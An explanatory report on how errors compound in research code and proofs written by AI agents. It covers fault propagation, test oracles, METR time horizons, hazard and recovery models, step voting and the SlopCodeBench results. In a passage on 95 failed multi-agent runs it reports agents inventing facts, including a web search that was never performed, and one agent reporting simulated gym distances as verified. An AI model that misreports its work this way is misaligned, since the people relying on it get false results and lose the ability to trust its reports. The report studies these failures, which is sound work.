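# How errors accumulate in research code and proofs written by AI models as projects grow

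## Background: errors in growing programs and proofs

AI language models now write research software and mathematical proofs so long that nobody reads every line. Each new function or lemma relies on earlier ones, so a mistake in one can spread to everything that depends on it. Even when every result is correct, the structure can become so tangled that nobody can safely extend the work. Researchers who rely on machine-written work face both problems, which have different remedies.

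### How an agent builds a program or a proof

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a file editor and a terminal. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it the user's request as text, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the text and sends all of the text back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model replies with a message instead of a tool request, which can happen even if the work is wrong.

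The text gets longer with every round, but a model can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter record and leaves the files on disk unchanged. Late in a project, a model may therefore call a function it wrote hours earlier when it has only a condensed record of how it came to write it. The model can reread the file, but the loop doesn't require it to.

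A long proof grows in much the same way. The model states and proves a lemma (an auxiliary result), then cites it without proving it again, just as a program can call a function without repeating its code.

A program or proof can grow in size, in dependencies, or in the number of changes made to it, and these don't always increase together. Lines and files measure the size of a program, and pages and lemmas measure the size of a proof. Dependencies, the links by which one piece relies on another, matter more for the spread of mistakes. A mistake in a function that five hundred lines all call can spread further than a mistake in one of many unrelated scripts, even if those scripts total ten thousand lines. A program can also stay the same length through a hundred rewrites.

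The length of the agent's run is another quantity. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists loop iterations, tool calls, clock time and changes to outside systems among its possible measures. It describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the damage came from the only two outside changes, a renamed account and a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty, so finding more errors in longer runs does not by itself show that the length caused the errors.

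### A wrong sign

Suppose an agent writes software for a study of coastal weather. The weather stations lie along a straight line that crosses the coast at kilometre *c*, and a station stands at kilometre *x*. Early on, the agent writes a helper function, a short piece of code for other code to call. It should return each station's distance from the coast, positive inland and negative at sea. The correct formula is *x − c*, but the agent writes *c − x*. For a station at kilometre 30 and a coast at kilometre 10, the function returns −20 instead of 20.

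Three later analyses call this helper:

- The first computes the average squared distance of the stations from the coast. Squaring removes the sign, and the average comes out right.
- The second estimates how temperature changes with distance inland. If the air really warms by a tenth of a degree per kilometre, the program reports that it cools by a tenth of a degree. Either answer is believable, because inland places are warmer than the coast in some seasons and colder in others.
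- The third takes the logarithm of the distance for inland stations. A negative number has no real logarithm, so the program stops with an error message.

The same mistake can occur in a proof. Let *s(x)* be the signed distance of a point *x* from *c*, positive when *x* is greater than *c*. A lemma claims that *s(x) = c − x* for every *x*, and three theorems cite it. The first states that the square of *s(x)* is smallest at *c*, which is true. The second states that *s(x)* falls as *x* grows, which is false but reads as naturally as the correct statement would. The third states that *s(x)* is negative when *x* is greater than *c*, which contradicts the definition, so an attentive reader will notice the error.

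A programmer may accept the average because the number is right, but a mathematician cannot accept the theorem about squares until somebody repairs its proof. Even a true statement is unproved if its proof uses a false lemma.

### Fault, propagation and failure

Engineers who build dependable computers have standard terms for this chain of events. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong and may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In everyday usage, "error" can refer to any of the three.

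In the example, the fault is the swapped formula, which lies dormant until an analysis calls the helper. The error then propagates as later work relies on the helper and carries the wrong value along. The value −20 enters all three analyses, but in the first it disappears before anyone outside the program could see it. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure. Counting faults therefore overstates the visible damage, but counting only visible failures misses faults that could cause failures when the code is used in a new way.

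The temperature analysis fails with a silent error, a mistake that produces a plausible result and no error message. The logarithm failure is easier to notice because it produces an error message, but the message points to the line that takes the logarithm, far from the helper that contains the fault.

Suppose the agent reads that message and puts a minus sign in front of the distance in the third analysis. The crash goes away and the logarithms are correct, but the temperature result is still wrong. A month later a student finds the fault and corrects the helper. The temperature result is now right, but the third analysis crashes again because it still has the extra minus sign. Software engineers call this a regression, which means something that worked before a change and fails after it (unrelated to the statistical method). The student's change was correct. The agent's patch caused the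 regression because it stopped the failure without correcting the fault.

Avižienis and colleagues also say a system fails when it meets its written specification but the specification did not describe what people needed. If the agent's instructions had themselves mixed up inland and seaward, the helper would match them and the temperature result would be just as wrong.

### Correct work that resists change

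If the agent had instead typed the correct formula, *x − c*, separately into each analysis without writing a helper, all the results would be right at first. But if the study then moved to a curved coastline, where the formula no longer holds, somebody would have to find and change every copy. This would be a nuisance with three copies, but with sixty, some of them using different variable names, somebody would probably miss one and introduce a new fault.

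This later cost of earlier design shortcuts is called technical debt. Technical debt affects maintainability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the ability to undergo modifications and repairs. They distinguish it from reliability, the continuity of correct service. A program can have either without the other. The version with a single wrong helper is well organised, which is why its fault reached three analyses at once and also why one edit to the helper repairs it.

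*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a paper on the oversight of coding agents, gives a more realistic case. A web application is designed so that all database requests pass through one dedicated layer of code. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue by keeping recent results in memory. The agent does so, but it fills that memory by querying the database directly instead of going through the layer. The program runs, passes its existing tests and responds faster. However, the code now breaks a rule that later developers will rely on, and the test results do not show it. The paper connects such drift to the software researcher Lehman's earlier observation that systems tend to become more complex unless somebody works to maintain their structure.

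The same can be true of proofs. A two-hundred-page argument may be valid at every step and yet repeat one calculation in eleven places, in inconsistent notation, with no indication of which hypotheses matter. Readers can verify every line and still be unable to use its method on the next problem.

### How people check programs

The simplest check is to run the program and see whether it stops. This exposes the logarithm and nothing else.

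A test is a small piece of code that calls the program with a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. The expected value comes from a test oracle, which is an independent source of the right answer. William Howden, in a 1981 passage that DevelopSense quotes, listed the forms an oracle can take, including tables, hand-calculated values and simulated results. For the helper, hand calculation is enough. With a coast at 10 and a station at 30, the answer must be 20, and one such test catches the fault. Independence matters because if the agent gets its expected value by running the helper and copying down −20, the test will pass for as long as the fault remains.

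*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys what testers do without a full specification to test against. A crash is an implicit oracle, because testers can tell that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. An earlier version of the program can also serve as an oracle if testers run both versions and look for differences. This works well for catching regressions but poorly for catching old faults. If the student had compared the corrected helper with last month's version, the correction would have shown up as the deviation. When nothing else is available, a person has to judge the output.

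Reading is the other main check. In code review, a colleague reads each change before it enters the project, usually as a "diff", which shows the lines added and removed. The diff for the temperature analysis contains a call to a sensibly named function. The function's formula is in another file that this change did not touch, so a reviewer can read every displayed line carefully and still miss the fault.

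### Why research code often lacks a test oracle

Researchers often write a program because nobody knows the answer, or because the calculation is too complex to do any other way, so they can't check its output against a known result as a shop can check an invoice total. They can check the helper with a hand calculation, but they can't look up the correct relation between temperature and distance for these stations, because that relation is what the program was written to find.

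In *Testing Scientific Software*, a review of 62 earlier publications, Kanewala and Bieman (2018) list the lack of an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, among the difficulties that come from the software itself. Faults can enter when scientists simplify a theory into a numerical model, turn the model into an algorithm, or write the code. A surprising output could come from a fault at any of these stages, or it could reflect the phenomenon being modeled. Kanewala and Bieman mention scientists who thought they had to change the physics in their model and later found small faults in the code. Such faults are harder to find because researchers usually check that a model fits the phenomenon but rarely test the code systematically.

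Researchers can instead run the program on reference data with known results, or compare it with a second program that somebody else wrote for the same purpose. They can also use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the output changes as expected when the input changes, without requiring the correct output for any single input. Whether this catches an error depends on which relation between input and output changes they test. For example, moving a station one kilometre inland should increase its distance from the coast by one kilometre. The helper with the wrong sign decreases it by one kilometre instead, so this test exposes the fault. But the same helper passes a test that moves the station and the coast together by five kilometres, because it correctly leaves the distance unchanged.

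### How people check proofs

A reader can check a theorem by following the steps of its proof, without the independent source needed to check a program's output. Authors check their own arguments first, colleagues may read a draft, and a journal sends the manuscript to referees. Checking takes up much of a mathematician's time. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations* reports that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky put his work at 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification. Referees have less time than authors and may take a routine-looking lemma on trust. In the example, a referee who does so will find that every later step follows.

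Voevodsky's project aimed to have computers do part of this labour. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that checks each inference of a proof written in a formal language. R&D World's *A new foundation for mathematics* states that mathematicians require the correctness of any proof to follow from axioms and statements already proven. A proof assistant applies that standard mechanically, and as strictly to a dull lemma as to the main theorem. If *s(x)* were defined as *x − c*, it would reject every attempted proof that *s(x) = c − x* for all *x*. But it would accept the lemma if the slip were in the definition itself, so that *s(x)* was defined as *c − x*.

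### People make these errors too

In the 2000s, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute used measurements of how crystals scatter X-rays to work out the structures of two proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. Jeffrey (2009) explains in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* that a conversion program written in the laboratory swapped the two members of each pair of measurements, which reversed the sign of the difference between them. The resulting map of the protein was a mirror image, and the group fitted a wrong structure to it. Jeffrey deliberately reversed the sign in data from two other proteins and found that the usual quality statistics were almost indistinguishable from those of the correct data.

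Chang's group used the software in four more studies. According to Gawrylewski in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, there was no earlier picture of the whole protein to compare with. One specialist had doubts from the start but could not prove them. The error was discovered only after another laboratory published a related structure in 2006. Chang's group retracted five papers, which other work had by then cited 729 times. Jeffrey, however, thinks the structure fit the data poorly enough to have warranted scepticism, and he blames the later refinement methods for making the fit look acceptable.

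Mathematics has comparable cases. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky, Carlos Simpson showed that the main theorem of a 1991 paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov is false, and the mistake is probably in the proof of Lemma 3.4. Machine-written mathematics also contains errors, including a sign error in the manuscripts that OpenAI released in 2026.

Beyond the fact that machine-written work contains errors, a researcher deciding whether to rely on it therefore needs to know how often errors enter, how fast they build up as the project grows, and who notices them before other work depends on the result.

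## Theory: when small errors compound and when they do not

The simplest theory of a growing project assumes that every step must be right, that each step is right with the same probability *p*, and that mistakes in different steps are independent. The chance that all *N* steps are right is then *p^N*. This compounding baseline drops below one half at 69 steps when *p* = 0.99 and at 693 steps when *p* = 0.999.

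Solving *p^N = s* for *N* shows that the success rate falls to a chosen level *s* after *N* = ln *s* / ln *p* steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and uses it to show that gains that look negligible on a test of single steps can greatly extend a run. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a run go about ten times as far before its chance of success falls to 50%. The paper offers the formula only as an illustration, because its experiments show that accuracy changes over a run.

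### Half-lives and time horizons

Steps are harder to count in a software project than in a puzzle, because a step in software might be a line, a function or a whole analysis. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, instead defines a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks of different lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to one half.

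*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave a value of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

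Researchers who need correct results should read these figures cautiously, because a program that is right half the time is of little use. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, and they had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. All their tasks also had automatic scoring, which much research code lacks.

Under the compounding baseline, an agent's horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, shrinks at a predictable rate as the required success rate rises. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that if it has not yet failed, it has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured by how long the work would take a human. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task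 squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, so an agent with a 16-hour half-life would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord thought close enough given the noise.

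Ord later changed his mind. A reanalysis of METR's data used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter *k* equals 1 when the hazard is constant and is smaller when the hazard falls over time. *k* was below 1 for every model and near 0.6 for most, compared with 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. He also noted that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

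But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling curve like this. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance that the agent gets through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, it would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 41%, the average of 81% and 1%. The curve flattens even though the hazard stays constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual horizon curves can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

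Zhao learns more from repeated runs of the same task. In the example, an agent that tries every one-hour task twice succeeds both times on 41% of them, the same as its success rate on single runs of two-hour tasks. The two rates are equal whenever the hazard is constant within each task and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If the hazard rises during a task, one two-hour run is harder than two one-hour runs, so the agent succeeds on both one-hour runs more often than on a single two-hour run.

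In METR's public records, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the five strongest models showed evidence of a rising hazard. In the newer release, that evidence disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose length was measured by timing people and excluded those with estimated lengths. Even if the hazard does rise, the reason could be that errors build up or that longer tasks contain disproportionately harder parts. Distinguishing between these explanations requires observing the same task at several lengths, which METR's data do not include.

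*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success on generated tasks that can be made as long as needed. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added step, as the baseline predicts. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length, and then their success rate dropped. Testing such a model only on short projects would not reveal the drop.

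### Errors that breed errors

The baseline assumes that a mistake leaves the odds of the next step unchanged. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task simple enough to rule out planning and knowledge as obstacles. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for mistakes to appear in more than half the runs.

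The researchers scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so one wrong total did not automatically make every later turn wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on, because either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it confused the models.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers, made a chosen share of those answers wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They use the term self-conditioning for a model making more errors once its own earlier errors are in its input. They suggest this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the likeliest way, and a record full of errors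 is likely to continue with another error.

Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, got worse when it contained some. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning never referred back to those answers. Deleting the history helped the other models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

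It is unclear how much of that immunity carries over to programming. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that an agent can get through a long task with a short context window if its software summarises the history, as Codex does. Summarising removes old mistakes from the conversation but not from the files, and an agent that extends its own program has to read its earlier code. A reasoning model can ignore an old total because the task specifies what to add next, but it can't ignore a function it is about to call. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks, but none consists of extending a large program.

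Evidence from working agents points the same way, though most of it is weaker. Wang and colleagues collect several such results. In Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), an agent that departed from the usual sequence of tool calls was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it again on the next call, with the model and task held fixed. In SWE-agent, an early coding agent, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. A difficult file could cause both failures, so these figures don't show that the first caused the second.

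Getting early steps right may also make later steps more likely to be right. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had GPT-5.2 predict eight moves of a puzzle at a time and found that when the first move was right, accuracy on the other seven stayed high. Here too, difficulty may explain part of the pattern, since the model is more likely to get the first move right in easy positions.

### Errors that somebody repairs

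The baseline leaves out that agents and people sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. Wang and colleagues model a run as being in one of three states. It is clean while nothing is wrong, contaminated while it contains an error that can still be repaired, and failed once the damage can no longer be repaired. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, and a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability *r* or fails with probability *b*.

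A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and it fails with probability *b*/(*r* + *b*). If *q* is small, the run is clean most of the time, so new errors arrive at a rate of about *q* per step. The failure rate is therefore about *qb*/(*r* + *b*) per step.

With *q* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.05, the failure rate without recovery is 0.01 per step, the same as in the baseline with *p* = 0.99. A recovery rate of *r* = 0.2 lowers it to 0.01 × 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.002. The half-life grows about fivefold, from roughly 69 steps to roughly 347, although the agent makes mistakes just as often. (An exact calculation from a clean start gives roughly 90 and 360 steps, a fourfold gain, because even an unrepaired error takes time to cause failure.) A recovery rate of only 0.05, equal to *b*, would halve the failure rate, as would halving the number of mistakes.

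In this model, a contaminated run counts as surviving, but a researcher who publishes the output of contaminated code publishes a wrong result. Silent errors have a low *b* because they don't cause crashes. If *b* and *r* are both zero, no run ever fails, yet with *q* = 0.01 only 37% of runs are clean after 100 steps. Raising *r* to 0.2 increases that to about 95%. A project that never breaks down can therefore be in worse condition than one that breaks down often and gets repaired.

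All these values are illustrative. The recovery rate depends on how reliably reviewers and tests catch errors and how reliably those errors are then removed, and both have to be measured.

### What happened inside 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues looked for such opportunities in the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. Most faults were poor decisions or invented facts, such as a web search that an agent reported but never performed.

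In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify distances to gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error in any run. Typically, the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one, so the same problem came back in another form. Returning to an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix the error in 35 runs. In 56 others, the agents would have repeated the error after going back, because the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop.

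These percentages don't give a value for *r*. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent made a mistake, corrected it and succeeded. The language model Claude did all the annotation, and no human has yet rechecked a sample of it. In a comparison with outside human labels, the first fault Claude identified was within one step of the decisive mistake labelled by humans in 59% of the 88 runs. The two labels are defined slightly differently, so perfect agreement was unlikely. Most tasks were general questions to research on the web, and the runs were short, so the figures for a month-long software project could be quite different.

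### The shape of a project

An error affects only the work that depends on it. Suppose a project has 100 pieces, each with a 1% chance of containing a mistake of its own, and a piece gives a wrong result if it or anything it relies on contains a mistake. The pieces might be separate scripts, a chain in which each relies on the one before, or 99 analyses that all call one shared helper.

| Layout of the 100 pieces | Chance that all are right | Average number of wrong results |
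|---|---|---|
| Separate scripts | 37% | 1 |
| One helper and 99 analyses that call it | 37% | 2 |
| A chain | 37% | 37 |

If each of *N* pieces is independently right with probability *p*, the chance that all of them are right is *p^N*, however they are arranged. For a researcher who needs one particular result, the number of pieces that result depends on matters more. When 100 pieces are each right 99% of the time, the last result in a chain is right only 37% of the time because it depends on all 100, while a separate script is right 99% of the time however many others there are.

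The average for the shared helper hides a large risk. Usually the helper is correct and one or two analyses are wrong, but in about one in a hundred projects the helper is wrong and so are all 99 analyses. The helper is therefore by far the best place to spend an hour of checking. A careless change to it can also do the most damage to previously correct work, which is how many regressions arise.

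More work usually depends on early pieces than on late ones. If faults in long projects enter as early as they did in the 95 runs, the average fault will do more damage than one placed at random. For programs, though not for proofs, the calculation is also too pessimistic in one way, because some errors disappear before they reach a result, such as a wrong sign on a value that the analysis later squares.

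Having a second way to reach the same conclusion can help both programs and proofs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted messages between agents in a large set of runs (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026, summarised by Wang and colleagues). Flat teams still succeeded in 53% of cases, because the correct information could reach its destination another way. Teams that worked in sequence or in a hierarchy succeeded in about 3%.

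### Voting on every step

If steps are small enough, a system can repeat each one and choose the answer by vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Under the compounding baseline, even a 50% chance of a flawless solution requires an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves.

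The system combines three measures. A separate call to the model handles each move, so no call includes the history of earlier ones. The system samples each move repeatedly until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. It also discards answers whose form suggests that the model's reasoning has gone wrong, because such answers tend to share the same mistake.

The arithmetic of voting explains why this can work. Suppose the model gets a move right with probability *p*, all its wrong answers agree with one another, and the votes are independent. The probability that the wrong answer is first to lead by *k* votes is then 1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*). At *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three, the chance of error is about one in a million per move, but the model still has only a 34% chance of getting through the whole puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. A few extra votes per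 move can thus make up for a millionfold increase in length.

By the same formula, voting makes things worse if *p* is below one half, because the wrong answer becomes more likely to win as the required lead grows. At *p* = 0.4, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time with a required lead of three votes and 98% with a lead of ten.

Pushkin and Abbé found such steps in a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of *n* pieces swap places along a row in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the Tower of Hanoi, they told the models the optimal strategy. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move in puzzles of up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Separate calls then become a weakness, because each later call receives only the current position and the model cannot detect that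 an earlier move was wrong. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck, which corresponds to *r* = 0 in the recovery model.

Puzzle length explains little of the results. With GPT-5.2, voting solved 96% of puzzles with 16 pieces a side, which take 288 moves, but none with 15 a side, which take 255. The shorter puzzle contained moves that this model consistently got wrong. Other models mostly had trouble with different moves, so a second model might catch some of the errors that repeated votes from the first would confirm.

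The proposed remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context at the difficult moves. The system first collects several independent votes on the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model works out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. The system then takes a vote across these longer attempts. With 13 pieces a side, LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate from zero with ordinary voting to 76%.

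LEAD still accepts a wrong move if all the first votes agree on it. It also depends on conditions that puzzles meet but research projects often do not. In the puzzles, the board position contains everything needed for the next move, and the models had the right strategy from the start. In a growing program, the next change may depend on a decision recorded in a file the models were not given, and every vote is then made without that information.

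## Controlled experiments: agents extending their own software

An agent may do badly late in a project because the later tasks are harder or because its own earlier work is hindering it. To tell which, researchers have to control the code the agent starts from. In one experiment from 2026, agents write small programs from scratch and extend them several times. In another, agents redo part of the history of large open-source projects twice, once starting each task from correct code and once starting from their own earlier code.

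### Small programs that keep growing

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 handwritten programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. One problem is a command-line tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, it has to find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches that match the structure of the code, then automatic replacements, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite it when the next languages are added, whereas adding a language takes little work if the agent keeps the handling of each one separate.

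At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new specification and the files it left at the previous checkpoint. The specification covers only what the program must accept and print, so the agent chooses the internal design. The agent can't see the tests or their results. It also starts without its earlier conversation, so it can learn about its own design only by reading the code.

The revised version of May 2026 tests 15 models in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, only in Python. It excludes problems that a leading agent could solve in one go, so low scores are partly by design.

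### What the pass rates count

An agent strictly solves a checkpoint if its program passes every test for the new requirement and for all earlier checkpoints. The best model, GPT 5.5, did this at 29 of the 196 checkpoints, or 14.8%. No model passed all the checkpoints of any problem.

Under this score, if an agent makes a mistake at the second checkpoint and never fixes it, every later checkpoint fails too, however good the new work is. Orlanski and colleagues therefore report two more lenient scores. The isolated score ignores tests from earlier checkpoints, and the core score counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows outright. GPT 5.5 passed 55 checkpoints (28.1%) on the isolated score and 131 (66.8%) on the core score.

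The objection is right about the size of the score, which nearly doubles without the old tests. But only 26 checkpoints failed purely because of an older requirement, while 141 failed at least one test of the new one. In 76 of those 141, the program did the main things correctly and went wrong on some less prominent case or on error handling. (The researchers call all older tests "regression" tests, although some cover features that never worked in the first place.)

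No model completed a problem, but this is weak evidence that errors accumulate, because zero completions would be likely even if they didn't. Under the compounding baseline, with a 28% chance of passing each checkpoint's own tests, GPT 5.5 would complete about 0.1 of the 36 problems on average.

Across the runs, the core score fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Failures on tests from earlier checkpoints cannot directly explain the lower scores, because core tests cover only the new requirement. One possible explanation is that when an agent crashed partway through a problem, the researchers counted all its remaining checkpoints as failures, which lowers the late scores. Another is that the last checkpoint is harder than the first, as structural search is harder than text search. No agent in SlopCodeBench starts a late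 checkpoint from good code, so the pass rates alone cannot show how much of the drop comes from harder requirements and how much from flaws in the agent's earlier code.

### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Tests measure only whether a program is correct. To measure its structure, Orlanski and colleagues start from cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds one more. They give every function a mass that also depends, more weakly, on its length in lines:

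mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Structural erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

For example, suppose a program has four functions, each with a complexity of 8 and 25 lines. Each function has a mass of 8 × √25 = 40, and none is above the cutoff, so erosion is 0. An agent then adds a feature by patching it into one of the functions, which grows to a complexity of 20 and 64 lines. That function's mass becomes 20 × √64 = 160, the total mass becomes 280, and erosion rises to 160/280 = 0.57. If the agent had put the same branches into two new functions of about 20 lines each, erosion would have stayed at 0.

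Because of the cutoff, a small change to a small program can shift the measure a lot. If four equally long functions all have a complexity of 10, erosion is 0, and a single extra branch in one of them raises it to 0.27. Erosion therefore means little for one small program and is more informative when averaged over many programs.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are needless or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

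Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are wasteful or duplicated. The researchers wrote 137 rules to find wasteful patterns, and a line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. For example, a 200-line program with 50 wasteful lines and 30 duplicated ones, including 10 that are both, has a verbosity of 70/200 = 0.35.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase occurred because longer programs have more functions of every kind, but erosion is a share, so it does not rise just because a program gets longer.

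One of the problems, a command-line program for managing shared computing resources, shows how this happens. Claude Opus 4.7 began with a main function of 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, in which each of seven options has two almost identical branches, so changing how the program reads its options now requires edits in fourteen places. Across the benchmark, most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which nearly doubled, while the density of the other wasteful patterns hardly changed.

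### Agents and human repositories

Programs that people write also decay. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, sampling up to 30 changes from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
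| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agent programs were much more verbose than the repositories, regardless of how popular the repositories were. Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. AI-written code in the newer repositories does not explain much either, because median verbosity was 0.156 before January 2024 and 0.168 afterward.

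The difference in growth rates may mean less than it appears to, because a step differs between the two columns. A checkpoint adds a whole feature, whereas the gap between two sampled changes in a repository could hold a small fix or a year of work. The programs differ too, since the agents wrote new command-line tools and small web services against a specification, while the repositories are projects that somebody thought worth maintaining. Programmers working through the same 36 problems would have made a fairer comparison, but the experiment didn't include any.

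Some well-regarded research software also scores badly. SciPy, a library of scientific routines, has an erosion of 0.44, and the machine-learning library scikit-learn has 0.41. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Such duplication can be a reasonable choice, but the formula treats it the same as careless duplication.

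### Whether erosion makes the next change harder

Erosion and verbosity are proxies that matter to a researcher if they predict later trouble, and SlopCodeBench offers little evidence that they do. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with its pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and a weak positive correlation with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). Line count correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502). Orlanski and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried other cutoffs and other ways of weighting length.

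So the experiment shows at most that it costs a little more for an agent to extend eroded programs. It does not show that those programs are more likely to fail when extended. Perhaps they were too small for structure to matter much, since an agent can reread a 240-line function in seconds. The experiment did not measure how hard such a function would be for a person to understand.

### Asking for better code

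The easiest remedy is to ask the model for cleaner code. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models an "anti-slop" prompt, which told them to avoid oversized functions, needless checks, deep nesting and similar habits. A "plan-first" prompt told them to plan before coding, write a simple solution, and then clean it up.

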